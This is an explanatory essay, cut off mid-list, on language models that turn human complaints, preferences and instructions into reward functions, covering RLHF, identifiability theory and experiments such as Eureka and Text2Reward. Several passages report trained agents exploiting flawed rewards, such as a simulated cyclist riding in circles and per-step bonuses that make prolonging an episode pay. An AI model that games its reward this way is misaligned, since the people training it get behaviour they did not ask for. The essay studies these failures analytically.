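# Language models as translators between human signals and reward functions

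## From human signals to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that its later actions earn more reward. People seldom state what they want as a number. They complain, give instructions, pick one answer over another, or close the window. In many training pipelines, a language model now reads what people said or did and produces something from which a computer can calculate a reward. The model acts as a translator, and its output is a translation of the human signal. A human signal is anything a person says, chooses or does that carries evidence of what they want, before any model has interpreted it.

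### Policy, reward function and reward model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, and the actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and the reward function is the rule that produces this number. The policy is the rule for choosing actions; formally, it maps each state to a probability for every action. At first the thermostat switches at random, but over many episodes it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. The reward function contains only what the designer managed to express, so anything left out, such as the heating bill, has no influence on the result.

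That reward fits on one line, but nobody has written a comparable formula for a good answer to a question. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, a reasonable explanation and a new deadline. The other tells the student to blame a busy schedule and adds that professors have to deal with it. Very few people could write a formula that picks the better answer, even though most can pick it immediately.

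Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, builds on that difference. Lambert describes its three steps using the example of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT largely followed. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions, using roughly 10,000 example answers. People then compare answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case, and the engineers use their choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would score or rank answers. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point limits how much it can change to raise its score.

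The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

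The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. Zeng and colleagues note that there is generally no unique reward function that best fits a set of preferences, although fixing the reward of one reference action restores uniqueness. People's choices therefore don't fully determine the reward, even in the standard pipeline, where no language model interprets them.

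### What each kind of signal leaves out

A comparison doesn't show precisely how strongly a person prefers one option to another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example where this matters. An evaluator always sees a value of 1 in actions of type A. In actions of type B, the evaluator sees a value of 10 in 40% of cases and overlooks it in the rest, scoring them 0. A wins most comparisons, although B's average score is 4. A poor answer can also win a comparison because the other answer is worse.

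Ratings recover some information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another, but people use the scale differently, so one person may give a 3 to an answer that another would give a 4. Ratings also make it hard to separate answers of similar quality, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out, because the rater judges each one alone.

People give instructions before there is any behavior to judge, and they don't specify how to measure success. "Keep the object stable" is clear to any person, but a robot's reward function has to express it through orientation, contact force, visual motion or a combination of these. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of work that uses large pretrained models to help build rewards, calls this distance between understanding a task and computing a reward for it the grounding gap.

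A free-text complaint is more informative than a preference because it can name the fault, and often the reason for it. *RLHF Deciphered* reports that labelers need only about three times as long to write language feedback as to give a preference, which is modest given the extra detail. But people who complain rarely mention what was right with the answer, and they almost never rank their points. People also speak imprecisely, and differently across cultures.

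Correcting a text means supplying a better version, which takes effort and skill, and the edited text does not show which edits mattered. A demonstration also comes with no bad example. So in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) paired each demonstration with random behavior and trained the reward model to prefer the demonstration. Being better than random is a low bar, and the person who gave the demonstration presumably had something more specific in mind.

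Behavior in logs is the easiest signal to collect and the most ambiguous. Lambert mentions time spent on a page, closing a tab and repeating a question to a language model. A reader may close a tab out of satisfaction or exasperation. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes treating these and all the other signals as choices, and assuming that the person picked, approximately, the option with the highest reward. Even switching a robot off then counts as evidence about what its owner wants. The method depends on knowing which options the person considered, and the inference goes wrong if the model of their choice omits one.

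Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving. Descriptive feedback, which concerns features of behavior instead of one whole episode, generally gave the best results. Each simulated description came with a number, the average true reward of a cluster of similar states and actions. Real complaints don't come with such a number, so language models are now used to supply it.

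### One complaint, four translations

For example, a parent might ask an assistant how to make slime at home, receive a long answer, and reply, "Too long, and you never said whether it is safe for my three-year-old." A language model can translate this reply into at least four things.

| Form | Translation | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Subtract 0.01 for every word beyond 150 | The objection to length | Safety, and the child |
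| Rubric item | "States whether it is safe for small children" | The missing safety information | Length, and the exact age |
| Preference summary | "Has a young child, likes short answers" | The child and the taste for brevity | The request for safety information, and the occasion |
| Label | "Bad answer" | The verdict | Both reasons |

The code is the most exact of the four, but the translator added the exact numbers. The parent never mentioned 150 words or a hundredth of a point. Under this rule, a 400-word answer loses 2.5 points and a one-word answer loses nothing, though at least anyone who can read the code can see this. Safety is harder to code. For example, a search for the word "safe" would reward advice to store the slime in a safe place.

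The rubric item keeps what the code lost. A rubric is a list of separate criteria for one task, and a judge, usually another language model, marks each as met or not. A second item could cover length, though the parent didn't say how to weigh the two. The parent also wanted a true statement about safety, but the item doesn't require the statement to be true, so an answer that wrongly calls the slime safe can still meet it.

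A preference summary describes the person, so it can be reused in other conversations. The PLUS method, for instance, gives such summaries to a reward model. Here the language model has turned a remark about one answer into a lasting preference. This is over-inference, a claim about a person that the evidence does not support. When the same parent later asks for a thorough explanation of a mortgage contract, the summary will lead the reward model to favor a short one. The summary also reduces the parent's wish to hear about safety to a biographical fact, so the reward model must infer why the child matters.

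Much of the label's appeal is that it fits the standard pipeline without changes. But "bad answer" doesn't include a reason, so the reward model has to infer one by comparing thousands of other labeled answers, and it may learn to penalize the topic or tone instead of the actual flaw.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) arranges training methods along a compression spectrum, from those that keep a written critique whole to those that reduce it to a single number. The label is at the compressed end. The other three forms are harder to order, because the code preserves the point about length more precisely than the summary does but leaves out the child entirely.

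These outputs also differ in how much interpretation they still need. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* separates the model's output from the later step that compiles it into a reward the environment can evaluate. Code needs almost no further interpretation because a computer can run it. A rubric item needs a judge, a summary needs a reward model or judge that can use it, and a label needs a reward model trained on many labels. In those three cases, a second model has to interpret the first model's output, and its errors add to those of the first.

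### The simplest case: a prompted model as the reward

In an early and very direct version of this approach, *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3's answers as the reward, without writing reward code or training a reward model. After each episode, GPT-3 received a prompt with four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (as a description or a few examples), a text account of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether this behavior met the objective. A small hand-built program converted "yes" to a reward of 1 and "no" to a reward of 0.

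The experiments used three games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, here the trained agent, accepts or rejects the split. The simulated users had private thresholds, such as rejecting anything below 30% or below 60%, and the prompt contained only examples of their decisions. In classic matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt named a well-known goal, such as equality or total welfare, without examples. In DealOrNoDeal, the agent bargained over books, hats and balls in a given style, such as stubborn or competitive, which the prompt conveyed through three annotated negotiations.

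| Game | Correct rewards, language model | Correct rewards, baseline | Agent accuracy, language model | Agent accuracy, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% |

In the first and third games, the baseline was a small network trained on the same handful of examples. This is a weak baseline, although in DealOrNoDeal it would have needed hundreds more examples to catch up. The comparison with the true reward is more informative. In DealOrNoDeal, agents trained on the true reward reached 84%, only four points above the 80% reached with the language model.

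In the Ultimatum Game, a single example with a short explanation from the user was enough for the language model to assign rewards with high accuracy. When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation, the share of correct rewards fell by about 32 percentage points on average.

All these figures measure fidelity, or how well the translation keeps what the person meant, against objectives the researchers defined themselves. To get closer to real intentions, they ran a pilot in which ten people each chose a negotiating style and explained three examples of it. On a five-point scale, participants gave an average of 3.72 to agents trained on their explanations and 1.56 to agents trained on the same examples with the yes and no labels reversed. The explanations clearly steered the agent, but an agent trained to do the opposite of what someone asked for is a weak baseline, and ten people is a small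 sample.

The arrangement also had practical drawbacks. The language model had to judge behavior throughout training, and it output only ones and zeros, so the user had no written rule to check. In later systems such as Eureka, a language model writes and revises reward code that people can read.

### Interpreting a person, or judging in their place

The games also differ in where the content of the reward came from. GPT-3 could not have learned from its training that a particular user rejects offers below 60%, so it had to get this from the examples. In the matrix games, the user contributed one phrase, and the model filled in the rest from its training. It defined three of the four goals correctly. It got Rawlsian fairness, which means making the worst-off player as well off as possible, only partly right, so a user who asked for that goal would have received a reward based on the model's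 flawed definition.

As a control in the matrix games, Kwon and colleagues deleted the objective from the prompt and asked only which options the players should choose. Accuracy fell to 19%, close to chance, so the earlier accuracy had depended on the user's phrase. The same control can be run on any translator. If the rewards hardly change when the human evidence is removed, they came mostly from the model's own assumptions.

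Some pipelines explicitly use a language model to produce rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists three sources of reward for language models: reward models trained on preferences, fixed rules such as checking a mathematical answer, and a language model acting as judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) includes a setting in which the judge receives only the question and the answer, reasons about them and returns a reward. What people want affects that reward only through the judge's training and instructions.

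Preference labels from models are attractive largely because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while a model's judgments have little noise but more bias. Collecting more data averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that every label shares.

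Most working systems mix the two roles. In Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic introduced for its Claude models, people provide the evidence by writing a list of principles, and a model then makes each judgment by deciding which of two answers better fits a principle from the list.

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) stay closer to what people wrote. They started with about 40,000 prompts, each with two answers and up to three written reviews per answer. A language model turned each review into yes-or-no principles, such as "code readability: no". Early spot checks showed that the model often invented principles, so the researchers required it to quote the passage behind each one and discarded those whose quotation did not match the review. Three volunteers then compared a sample of 126 principles with the reviews, and a majority agreed with the model in 88.9% of cases.

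That figure covers only what the model added, not what was lost. The largest loss was deliberate. To guard against eccentric opinions, Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if every other reviewer of the same answer had raised something similar, which cut the number of principles from 1.2 million to about 100,000. If the parent had been one of three reviewers, "too long" might well have survived, but the question about the three-year-old would have survived only if both other reviewers had also thought of small children.

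## What theory says about ambiguity and lost information

The consensus filter in RLBFF removed about 1.1 million principles, which the researchers could count because they had the lists from before and after. Nobody has such a list of what the reviewers originally wanted. A translator has to infer this using only what people wrote or chose. Behavioral scientists and mathematicians have worked out a good deal about how far such inference can succeed, and most of their results hold for any translator, however capable.

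### Many rewards fit the same choices

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that learns what to order by recording what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags in the house. Since the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders bigger ones, and then more of them. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner now eats far more Doritos than they want to.

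Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem. The goal concerns a mental state, but the data contain only behavior, so inferring the mental state requires a theory of how mental states produce behavior. They compare it to sonar, where converting a ping's return time into a distance requires knowing how fast sound travels in water of that temperature, pressure and salinity. Collecting more pings would not replace that knowledge.

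They also describe an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks posts by predicted engagement. The audit found that Feed placed posts by friends of another race lower, although users said in a survey that they valued those posts just as much. The pattern did not appear in friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. A translator would have written a different reward from these users' clicks than from their survey answers.

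Without a theory of behavior, almost nothing about the reward is certain. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns wants into actions. The observed policy is π = p(R), and the task is to recover R from π alone. Suppose someone always picks the shorter of two answers. They might like short answers and choose well, like long answers and reliably choose the wrong one, or not care about length and pick by habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so observing more choices can't distinguish them. In fact, for any reward function, some planner would produce the observed policy.

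The usual way to choose among explanations of the same behavior is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and argue that this preference doesn't help, because absurd explanations are among the shortest and one that reverses every preference is about as short as the sensible one. Identifying the sensible explanation therefore requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that people mostly choose what they like.

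For short answers, that assumption is hard to doubt, but problems arise when several assumptions are reasonable. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the example of two clips of an agent, one with a higher sum of rewards and the other with better decisions. Which clip people prefer depends on whether they judge by the reward collected or by the decisions. The same choice therefore implies different reward functions, depending on how the designer thinks people judge.

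A language model that turns "too long" into reward code resolves the ambiguity with assumptions from its training, and the code doesn't record them. These assumptions are often good, which is much of the reason to use a language model. But two translations can both fit everything a person said and still assign different rewards, and rechecking them against what the person said won't show which is right.

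### Rewards that look different and are equally faithful

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions are indistinguishable given each kind of data, and which differences between them don't matter for each use of a reward. If two rewards fit the data and lead to the same best policy, an engineer who only wants that policy can use either.

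The best-known harmless difference is potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding the following term to a reward never changes which policies are best:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, and the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, as long as it gives 0 to states that end the episode. Over an episode, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted one step later, and the discount makes the two terms cancel exactly. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy starts from s₀, so every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount.

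Rewards without this form can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles because it gained reward when approaching the goal and lost none when moving away. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the cyclist loses as much reward riding away as it gained riding in, so a full circle earns nothing if we ignore discounting.

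Language models don't have to write rewards of this kind. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that the programs in their experiments carry no such guarantee. A one-time bonus for picking up a key can't accumulate, but it can still change which behavior scores best. A bonus given at every step is riskier because it can make prolonging the episode score higher than finishing the task.

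Two reward programs may be equally faithful even if they share almost no code. Other programs may train very different agents just because one gives a bonus once and the other gives it at every step. Comparing code is therefore a poor way to measure fidelity. It makes more sense to compare the programs' effects, at one of three levels.

| Level of fidelity | Two rewards agree if | What can still differ |
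|---|---|---|
| Same labels | They pick the same winner in every comparison collected | Verdicts on anything outside the sample, and the size of every gap |
| Same ranking of behavior | They put all policies in the same order by average total reward | The scores of partial episodes, and how fast training goes |
| Same best policy | The same policies come out on top | The order of everything below the top |

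If two reward functions rank policies the same way, they also agree on the best policy. Agreement on preference labels isn't simply stronger or weaker than either of these. Shaping can change which of two short clips is preferred, because it adds reward to a clip that ends near the goal, but it doesn't change the ranking of whole policies.

The opposite failure is more worrying. Suppose a cautious answer is always worth 5 to a user, and a bold one is worth 8 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so 4 on average. The cautious answer is the better policy. Now suppose a translation scores these outcomes 5, 12 and 0. It ranks every pair of outcomes correctly, but the bold answer now averages 6, so training will favor it. Skalse and colleagues show that where chance plays a role, even error-free comparisons may not determine the best policy, because they give the order of outcomes but not the distances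 between them. Raters who make mistakes can be more informative. If they err more often when two options are close, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their error rate reveals the size of the gap.

An agent can behave correctly more or less often than the rewards it is trained on are correct. In the experiments by Kwon and colleagues, agents in the matrix games chose correctly more often than GPT-3 rewarded correctly, while the reverse was true in DealOrNoDeal.

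Which level matters depends on how the reward will be used. Training rarely finds the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking. Rewards that agree on the best policy in one environment may also disagree in another. If engineers learn a reward in one environment and use it in another where actions have different effects, then for a broad class of data the learned reward can imply anything wherever the effects differ.

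### What a translation cannot add

Ambiguity passes down a pipeline. Skalse and colleagues prove that if some data cannot distinguish two rewards, then nothing computed from those data can distinguish them either. Information theory has a counterpart in terms of probability, the data-processing inequality. Let W be what a person wants, S the signal they give and Z the text that a translator makes from it. If Z depends on W only through S, then

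I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; S),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

For example, suppose a user complains for one of four equally likely reasons, which are length, safety, accuracy and tone. A complaint that names the reason carries two bits of information about it. A translation that records only whether the problem was content (safety or accuracy) or style (length or tone) keeps one bit. The label "bad answer" keeps none, because it is the same in all four cases, so no reward model trained on that label alone can recover the reason.

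Under the condition "only through S", any of the user's earlier conversations that the translator looks up count as part of the signal. The translator can also use general knowledge about people. From the complaint about slime, a model might infer that the parent wants non-toxic ingredients, since most parents of three-year-olds do. That is probably right, and it may help a reward model that lacks this knowledge. But the model would infer the same about any parent who wrote those words, so the inference adds no information about this parent beyond what the signal already contains.

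Even a seemingly minor omission from the data can be impossible to correct for. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers a data set of choices by two or more types of user that doesn't record who made which choice. As long as the probability of a choice varies continuously with reward, no algorithm can reliably learn from this data how the options rank by average reward across users. A translator that pools everyone's complaints into one rubric also discards the information about who said what.

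Engineers can have a better model translate the original complaints next year only if they keep the complaints themselves, not just the labels.

The inequality might seem to be an argument against translating at all, and it would be a good one if reward models had unlimited data and computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, reply with the example of encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, an intercepted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans before decryption as after it. But anyone who can't break the code learns nothing from the encrypted version. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of models that the learner is able to use:

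I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error, measured as negative log probability, that any model in V can reach when predicting Y from X. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average error without X. If V contains every possible model, I_V is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds, but if V is limited, processing can create usable information, as decryption does.

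Scarce data also limit a learner. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from N examples. The bound typically shrinks as 1/√N and grows with the complexity of the family. A reward model with twenty comparisons and thousands of features can fit all twenty in countless ways, most of which predict the next comparison poorly. If a translator first reduces the options to length and safety, far fewer ways remain. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) provides some evidence for this from people's choices. Steering a preference model towards ten named dimensions improved its predictions of held-out choices about moral dilemmas and movies.

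A short Z helps only if it keeps the relevant information, and even then only on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the corresponding measure can be negative for a single case, meaning the model would have predicted better without the input. The summary "likes short answers" could be such a case when applied to the parent's mortgage question.

### Errors that every translation shares

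Collecting more ratings averages out independent errors, but not an error that all the ratings share. If raters' errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the average of n raters has a standard error of σ/√n. With σ = 1, that is 0.1 for 100 raters and 0.01 for 10,000. But if one language model translates all the ratings and scores long answers 0.3 too high, the average score of a long answer settles at a value 0.3 too high, however many people take part.

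The typical total error is √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.316 with 100 raters and 0.300 with 10,000, so a hundred times as much data removes about 5% of the error. Averaging the scores of twelve raters directly, without the translator, would give a standard error of 0.29, slightly lower than the error with 10,000 raters and the translator.

Such a bias does no harm if it raises every answer's score equally, because the Bradley–Terry formula cancels it. But if the model adds 0.3 only to the scores of long answers, a long answer beats an equally good short one 57% of the time instead of 50%. More data will make the reward model's estimate of that 57% more precise, and a policy trained on the reward model learns to write longer answers.

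Using several translators helps less when their biases are correlated. Suppose five models each have a bias of typical size 0.3. If the biases are independent, their average has a typical size of about 0.13. If the biases have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for models trained on much the same text, the typical size is 0.23, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.21.

Asking one model several times exposes some errors. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, agents in a grid world had to find a key and open a door. Differences between the reward programs the language model wrote accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in the agents' success (uncertainty interval 66% to 100%). Repeated training runs on a single program would hardly have shown this variation. An engineer who generates and tests five programs will notice it, but a mistake that occurs in all five doesn't contribute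 to it.

Human raters also share biases. People with a weakness for Doritos, for example, would all skew the pantry's data in the same direction. Kleinberg et al. suggest collecting a small amount of better evidence, such as people's considered views, and using it to learn how the plentiful signal is biased. In the example above, the average of direct answers from 100 people would have a standard error of 0.1, small enough to detect a bias of 0.3 and roughly correct it.

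### The written reward as evidence of intent

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) responds to these problems by treating the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular situations in mind, rather than taking it literally. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice expects her robot to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover.

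They assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward the better it works in the environment she has in mind:

P(written reward | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β · average true reward of the resulting behavior)

The number β represents how good the designer is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the one she wrote. Rewards that would have led to the same behavior in the training environment remain about equally plausible. Since that environment had no lava, a true reward with a heavy penalty for lava is as plausible as one with no penalty. A robot that plans for the worst plausible case therefore goes around the lava.

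Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Robots that followed the reward literally entered the lava more often than robots that used the inference. This held even when the robots had no indicator for lava and worked from 50 raw measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target. The robots that used the inference did worse because they searched for a reward that was a weighted sum of the raw measurements, but the behavior they had to explain was planned on the classifier's labels, which are not such a sum.

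The same reasoning applies to the parent's complaint. A model wrote "subtract 0.01 for every word beyond 150" after a conversation about slime. Treated as evidence, the rule gives a good deal of information about the right length for recipes and very little about the right length for answers on mortgage contracts, so a system asked about a mortgage should stay uncertain about the length, or ask.

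A robot that plans for the worst case by avoiding everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. A more serious problem for language models is that the method assumes the designer's mistakes are independent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic mistakes to later work. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by having designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combining these as separate observations. If the same language model wrote all of these rewards, the method would treat any bias they shared as independent evidence and infer the wrong reward with more confidence. Considering several possible rewards is still a sensible precaution, and *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does this when inferring a language model's objective from its answers.

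### The size of the loss

None of this measures how much information a working pipeline loses. The bias of 0.3 was an assumption. The data-processing inequality holds whether a translation loses all of the information or none of it. Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and people whose choices fit the model exactly.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, examine what happens when no set of scores can reproduce people's choices, for example because people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Bradley–Terry training then finds the scores whose predictions come closest to those choices, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The learned reward therefore depends partly on which comparisons someone collected, and its error varies from one data set to the next.

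Measuring that distance directly would require knowing W, and with real people nobody does. In a simulator, researchers can write the true reward themselves.

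## Simulator experiments: language models that write reward code

A simulator can check whether a simulated robot hand has turned a block to the right position, so researchers can test a translation directly. They give a language model a description of a task, train a policy on the reward code it writes, and score the policy with a metric they fixed in advance. If R is the generated reward, A(R) the policy that training produces from it, and F the task score, the aim is to find the R that maximizes F(A(R)).

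A generated reward can help even when a task already has a score. Many task scores are 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so a policy has nothing to learn from until it succeeds, and one that starts with random movements may never succeed. Reward code can give credit for partial progress, such as moving the fingers closer to a handle, and the score is then needed only to grade the result.

### Eureka's search over reward programs

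In *EUREKA*, the best-known system of this kind, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots. The prompt contained a short task description and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the available measurements, such as fingertip positions. It left out any existing reward. GPT-4 had to return a program that computes the total reward and lists each component separately.

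In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 programs, and the system trains a policy on every one. The system then gives GPT-4 the program whose policy got the highest task score, along with a text report on the training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revisions. The search runs for five rounds and keeps the best program from any of them. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, so the best program for each task was chosen from up to 400.

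The text report gives the value of every reward component at several points during training. The prompt includes advice on reading it. For example, a component whose value hardly changes is probably not guiding the policy, and one far larger than the others needs rescaling. In one run with a humanoid robot, the reward for upright posture stayed near 3.3 while the reward for speed climbed from about 1 to over 200. GPT-4 rescaled both and added a penalty for wasted energy, and the task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues reduced the report to the task score alone, average performance on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

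A revision can raise the score even when its code doesn't match GPT-4's description of it. In a task where a hand rotates an object, GPT-4 described a penalty for large angular velocities. Its code subtracts exp(−10(v − 5)) only when the speed v is above 5. The penalty is 0.90 at a speed of 5.01, 0.37 at 5.1, and less than 0.0001 at 6, so it is largest just above the limit and almost zero when the object spins fast. The task score, which is the only test the search applies, still rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

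### Higher scores than the experts, with different rewards

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, across 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot. They reported that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks. The detailed results suggest that this means 24 of the 29, including those where Eureka only matched the experts. The average improvement was 52%, on a scale that limits how much any single task can contribute.

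Each side had an advantage in the comparison. The training settings had been tuned to suit the experts' rewards, and Eureka picked its programs from hundreds of candidates using the same score later used to compare them with the experts' rewards. The two approaches also work well together. For a task with a kettle and a bucket, GPT-4 started from the expert's program and raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which measurements matter but are not as good at combining them into a reward.

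Ma and colleagues computed the generated rewards and the experts' rewards on the same training steps for the nine tasks mentioned above, and found that most were only weakly correlated. A few of the successful generated rewards were negatively correlated with the experts'. One of these, for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet, had a correlation of −0.30 and improved on the bare task score by about 12 times as much as the expert's reward did. Its main term is exp(20d), where d is how far the drawer is open. At the success threshold of 0.39, this term is about 2,440, while the two terms for bringing the hand to the handle can't exceed 1 each, so the program rewards almost nothing but an open drawer.

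That may be a good translation of an instruction to open the cabinet. Rewards can differ at every step and still favor the same behavior, as with potential-based shaping, so a low correlation doesn't prove that anything was lost. But if the experts also cared how the hand gripped the handle, the task score would not show that this preference had been lost.

### A person's comments in place of the score

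For one task, teaching a humanoid to run, Ma and colleagues replaced the score with a person's comments. In each round, GPT-4 wrote a single reward program, and the person described the result in everyday language.

Under the first reward program, the humanoid moved in forward squat jumps. After a person asked for running, GPT-4 added a reward for alternating legs, and the humanoid waddled like a duck with its torso close to the ground. GPT-4 then penalized a low torso, and the humanoid hopped on one foot. The fourth program discouraged hopping but omitted the penalty for a low torso. The person noticed and asked for the penalty back, and GPT-4 restored it in the fifth program. The fourth program had also dropped a reward for height, which the person didn't mention and GPT-4 didn't restore.

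Anyone who had watched a video could have made the first three comments, but the fourth required comparing two programs, or at least GPT-4's descriptions of them.

The code has another fault that even a careful reader of those descriptions would have missed. From the second round on, it includes a penalty labeled as applying when both feet are off the ground. The penalty uses positions 54 and 55 in the robot's list of measurements. According to the simulator code that Ma and colleagues print, those positions hold the forces at two joints, and the force sensor readings only begin at position 75, so the penalty doesn't measure whether the feet are off the ground.

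Twenty students who had not worked on the project then watched two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with comments and one of the humanoid trained on Eureka's best original reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. In this case people preferred the policy with the worse score, but 20 opinions about one pair of videos are little evidence of how often the method works.

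### Free-form code and fixed templates

*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) puts a person in this position from the start, instead of searching by task score. GPT-4 writes a reward program from the instruction and a compact description of the environment, sometimes with one worked example from another task. The system runs the code to catch errors, trains a policy, and shows the user a video of the result and a learning curve, but not the code.

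On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on reward code written by a language model did about as well as, or better than, those trained on experts' rewards. Policies for six new movements, including a back flip, succeeded in 94% to 100% of trials, although the researchers judged success themselves from videos.

The feedback could specify what the instruction had left out. When told to make a four-legged robot lie down, GPT-4 wrote a reward that left the robot on its back, and one sentence about the torso's orientation fixed this. In a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started with a worked example, but helped less when it had started without one. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, so ordinary users might do worse.

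Xie and colleagues also compared the generated programs with the experts' and found omissions. In a door-opening task, GPT-4 left out the final stage, in which the robot holds the door steady. As a result, the policy learned faster and finished the task in a slightly different way. This was an improvement as measured by success rate, but the expert presumably had a reason for including that stage in the reward.

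Language to Rewards, a 2023 method by Yu and colleagues, gives the language model much less freedom. One model fills in a template that describes the motion in plain words. A second model converts each line into a call to a reward function that an engineer wrote beforehand. In the version Ma and colleagues built for comparison, the reward for the running humanoid specified only a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and an angle of 0 to the target.

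Such a reward is easy to check, because a person only has to read three numbers. The model also can't add a penalty that uses the wrong measurement. But the reward can't express anything the engineer didn't foresee. The humanoid reward did no better than the task score alone, and in Xie and colleagues' experiments the templates worked for only two tasks in one of the benchmarks. The templates describe each object by a single point, which is of little use for pushing an office chair. Both comparisons used adapted versions of the method, which Yu and colleagues had designed for a controller that plans movements, not for reinforcement learning.

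### How generated rewards fail

Eureka can discard hundreds of bad programs without anyone inspecting them. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang and colleagues examine such bad programs, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Most of their tasks are in simple grid worlds. One task, DoorKey-8×8, is the key-and-door task from the previous section. Without extra reward, the agent earns nothing until it reaches a goal beyond the door.

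They found two common failures and a rarer one:

- **Reward flooding.** The program pays a small amount at every step, and the total drowns out the reward for finishing the task.
- **Misunderstanding the environment.** The program mixes up the codes for actions, for instance, or reads a field that doesn't exist.
- **Weak shaping.** The bonuses are too small to guide the agent.

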